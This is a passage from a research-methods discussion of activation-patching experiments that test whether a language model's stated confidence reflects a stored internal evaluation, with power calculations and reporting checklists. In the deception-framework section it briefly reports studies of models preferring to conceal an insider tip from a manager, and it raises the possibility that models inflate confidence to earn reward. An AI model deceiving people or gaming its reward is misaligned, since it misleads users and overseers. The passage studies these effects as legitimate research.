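| Original | From a high-confidence donor | 74 |
| Original | From a low-confidence donor | 55 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Recomputed from the new text | 62 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Original ones restored | 75 |

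The low-confidence donor lowers the rating by 25 points and the high-confidence donor lowers it by 6, which suggests that inserting any foreign activations lowers the rating somewhat. The effect specific to confidence is therefore the difference between the two donors, 74 − 55 = 19 points. This assumes that both donors disrupt the model equally, so the experimenters should match the donors for length, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

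The wrong answer lowers confidence by 18 points when the model recomputes its activations, but by only 5 when the original activations are restored. So 13 of the 18 points depend on the post-answer position, and the text produces the other 5 by other routes. This pattern fits a stored evaluation better than a readout or a learned story. A more extreme donor or a sillier wrong answer would have given different numbers, so these results don't show that the state matters almost four times as much as the text.

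*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that confidence training in Llama 3 8B sharpened the late mapping from the model's activations to the number it gives. A sharper mapping makes every donor effect larger, even if the model's internal signal is no better than before, so a comparison of the model before and after training should divide each effect by the difference between the donors' own ratings.

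Suppose the donors' ratings were 90 and 70 before training and the effect was 6 points, so the ratio of the effect to the gap between the ratings was 0.30. If the same donors' ratings are 85 and 25 after training and the effect is 19 points, the ratio is 0.32. Nearly all the growth in the effect would then come from the model using a wider range of numbers.

### How many questions?

Each question appears in every condition, so the relevant spread is that of the differences within questions. If these have standard deviation s, and the experimenters want to detect an average difference of δ, the formula that Miller (2024) gives in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reduces to:

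n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × s² / δ²

For a 5 percent significance level, the first z is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the second is 0.84. With s = 25 and δ = 5:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 7.84 × 25 = 196

So **about 196 questions would be enough to detect a 5-point text effect.** Detecting a 2.5-point effect would take four times as many. Comparing the trained model's effect with the twin's takes more questions because both effects are uncertain. If their errors are independent and equally large, detecting a 5-point difference between them takes about 392 questions.

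Several predictions in the table are "no change", and failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. The experimenters should decide in advance the largest effect they will treat as negligible. If they choose 5 points and the true effect is zero, they need about 214 questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with the standard pair of one-sided tests, that the effect is within that limit.

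*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits, along with a null test and positive controls. Here, a null test could patch a question's own activations back in, which should change nothing. A positive control could supply the answer to an unrelated question, which should sharply lower confidence.

Several wordings of one question are not independent observations, and neither are many swaps from one donor. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore resamples whole questions to estimate uncertainty. It also cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

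### Unnatural activations

A patch can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Such a state may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate a pathway the model never normally uses and still produce the expected output.

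An activation swap avoids mixing coordinates because it inserts a complete set of activations from a real run. But it pairs those activations with the text of a different question, which doesn't happen in a normal run.

Kumaran and colleagues checked how far their interventions moved the activations at the patched position. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, show that such checks can miss interventions that succeed only through pathways that are inactive on ordinary test prompts. They planted hidden pathways of this kind in four models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations identified these interventions with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5, because the misleading interventions tended to look more natural than the others.

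Liu and Chen got better results by limiting activity in later parts of the network to the range seen in ordinary runs with the same output. If the patch's effect then disappears, the effect probably depended on unnatural activity. This check identified the misleading cases with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range. When only the combination of units was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

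A laboratory could apply the same check to the low-confidence donor, using ordinary runs that ended with a rating near 55. If the rating then rose back towards 74, the 19-point effect would be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

### Backup pathways and misleading donors

Backup pathways can instead hide a real effect, as the written reasoning probably did in Magistral. In the worked example, the last token of "Sydney" could carry a low evaluation past the restored position and account for the remaining 5-point fall. Restoring both positions would test this, though it would also restore part of the original answer. A laboratory would do better to start with a model that answers without written reasoning.

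Donor activations may also carry information other than confidence. If the low-confidence donor came from a question about an obscure award and the high-confidence donor from a question about a capital, the swap may transfer the type of question. Taking both donors from the same question removes this difference. For example, the experimenters could ask for the capital of Canada and record the activations once after "Ottawa" and once after "Toronto". A signal based only on the question would be the same in both.

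Even these donors might transfer readiness to commit to an answer rather than a judgement that the answer is correct, a possibility raised by *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Changing the stakes described in the request would help distinguish the two.

### Prompt wording and what to report

The experiment should repeat its main comparisons with several prompt wordings, including one that tells the model to sound confident. If the donor effect stays the same while every rating rises, the instruction probably acts after the stored signal.

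Prompt wording also affects token confidence, the measure that researchers usually compare with stated confidence. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and computed its token confidence after different prompts. After a bare question, token confidence averaged 15 percent and had an AUROC of 0.57. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it averaged 73 percent and had an AUROC of 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it looked better than token confidence after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instructions, not from where the answer started.

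A laboratory that used the bare question could wrongly conclude that training gave its model information that token confidence lacked. Kim and Kang base a reporting checklist on their results, and it applies to this experiment as follows.

| What to report | Use in this experiment |
|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | Keep them the same for all three versions |
| The answer that each score refers to | Stated confidence, token confidence and correctness must concern the same answer |
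| The full text before the answer when computing token confidence | Use the prompt that produced the answer |
| How token probabilities are combined | Use one method throughout |
| The rule for marking answers and the answer format | Accept correct answers in other words |
| Calibration error, its bins and a ranking measure | Give AUROC beside ECE |
| Uncertainty in paired differences | Call one measure better only if the intervals support it |
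| The source and exact wording of supplied answers | List every wrong answer and rewording |

The experimenters should add the patched layers and positions, the rule for choosing donors, and the results for every donor type.

### From a result to a claim about mechanism

Shkolnikov developed a causal framework for research on deception, but much of it applies to confidence. One of the four mistaken inferences he describes is **deferred commitment**, in which researchers treat a later report as proof of an earlier state, as with the secret choices that no model had made. A stated confidence of 80 likewise doesn't show that the model had any confidence before the request. A donor effect at the post-answer position is better evidence, because that position comes before the request.

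**Selection misattribution** means treating a sampled output as the model's preference. In Shkolnikov's tests, when the sampling settings allowed false replies, about one sampled reply in five was false, even when the model gave the true reply a higher probability. The experimenters should therefore average all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using one sampled number, which would also remove sampling noise from the comparison.

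Another mistake, **utility misattribution**, is assuming that a model prefers a false statement because it benefits from misleading someone. To test this, Shkolnikov varied whether a fictional manager already knew about an insider tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. Similarly, high confidence after training is evidence that a model inflates its ratings to earn reward only if changing the reward changes the ratings.

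**Emergence misattribution** is crediting the model with a strategy that came from its prompt or training. The twin helps avoid this error by showing how much of the reporting skill comes from learning to judge answers in general.

### Results that would count against each account

A clear fall in confidence for "Sydney" would be evidence that the stated confidence is not a readout of how sure the model was when it chose "Canberra". A difference between the "Ottawa" and "Toronto" donors would also be evidence of this, since the model was equally sure before both answers.

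If wrong answers left the rating unchanged even though the model called them false when asked directly, that would be evidence against later evaluation. If wrong answers lowered the rating but donors had no effect, even after the experimenters had patched the likely backup positions at the same time, that would cast doubt only on the stored version.

A learned story based on the question and habit can't explain different ratings after the "Ottawa" and "Toronto" donors, because the recipient's text and the donors' question are the same in both cases. But a difference would count against the story only if it remained after the check for unnatural activity. Even then, the story could explain part of the rating, for example if the model habitually starts from 90.

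These results concern how the model produces its stated confidence. If the donor ratio did not grow with training, or grew as much in the twin, that would count against the claim that training the model on its own answers made it better at reporting its own state.

A trained model might also be well calibrated on ordinary questions but barely respond to donors. Tang and colleagues found this combination in their neuron reports, so they mixed ordinary training examples with ones where they overwrote the neuron's value and rewarded the model for reporting the new value. Reports then followed interventions much better and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to new token positions, but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

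A laboratory could adapt this by inserting donor activations during confidence training and rewarding the model for giving the donor's rating. But unlike a neuron's value, which is known, the donor's rating is itself a report that may be wrong. The activation swap would also no longer be an independent test, because the model would have trained on it.
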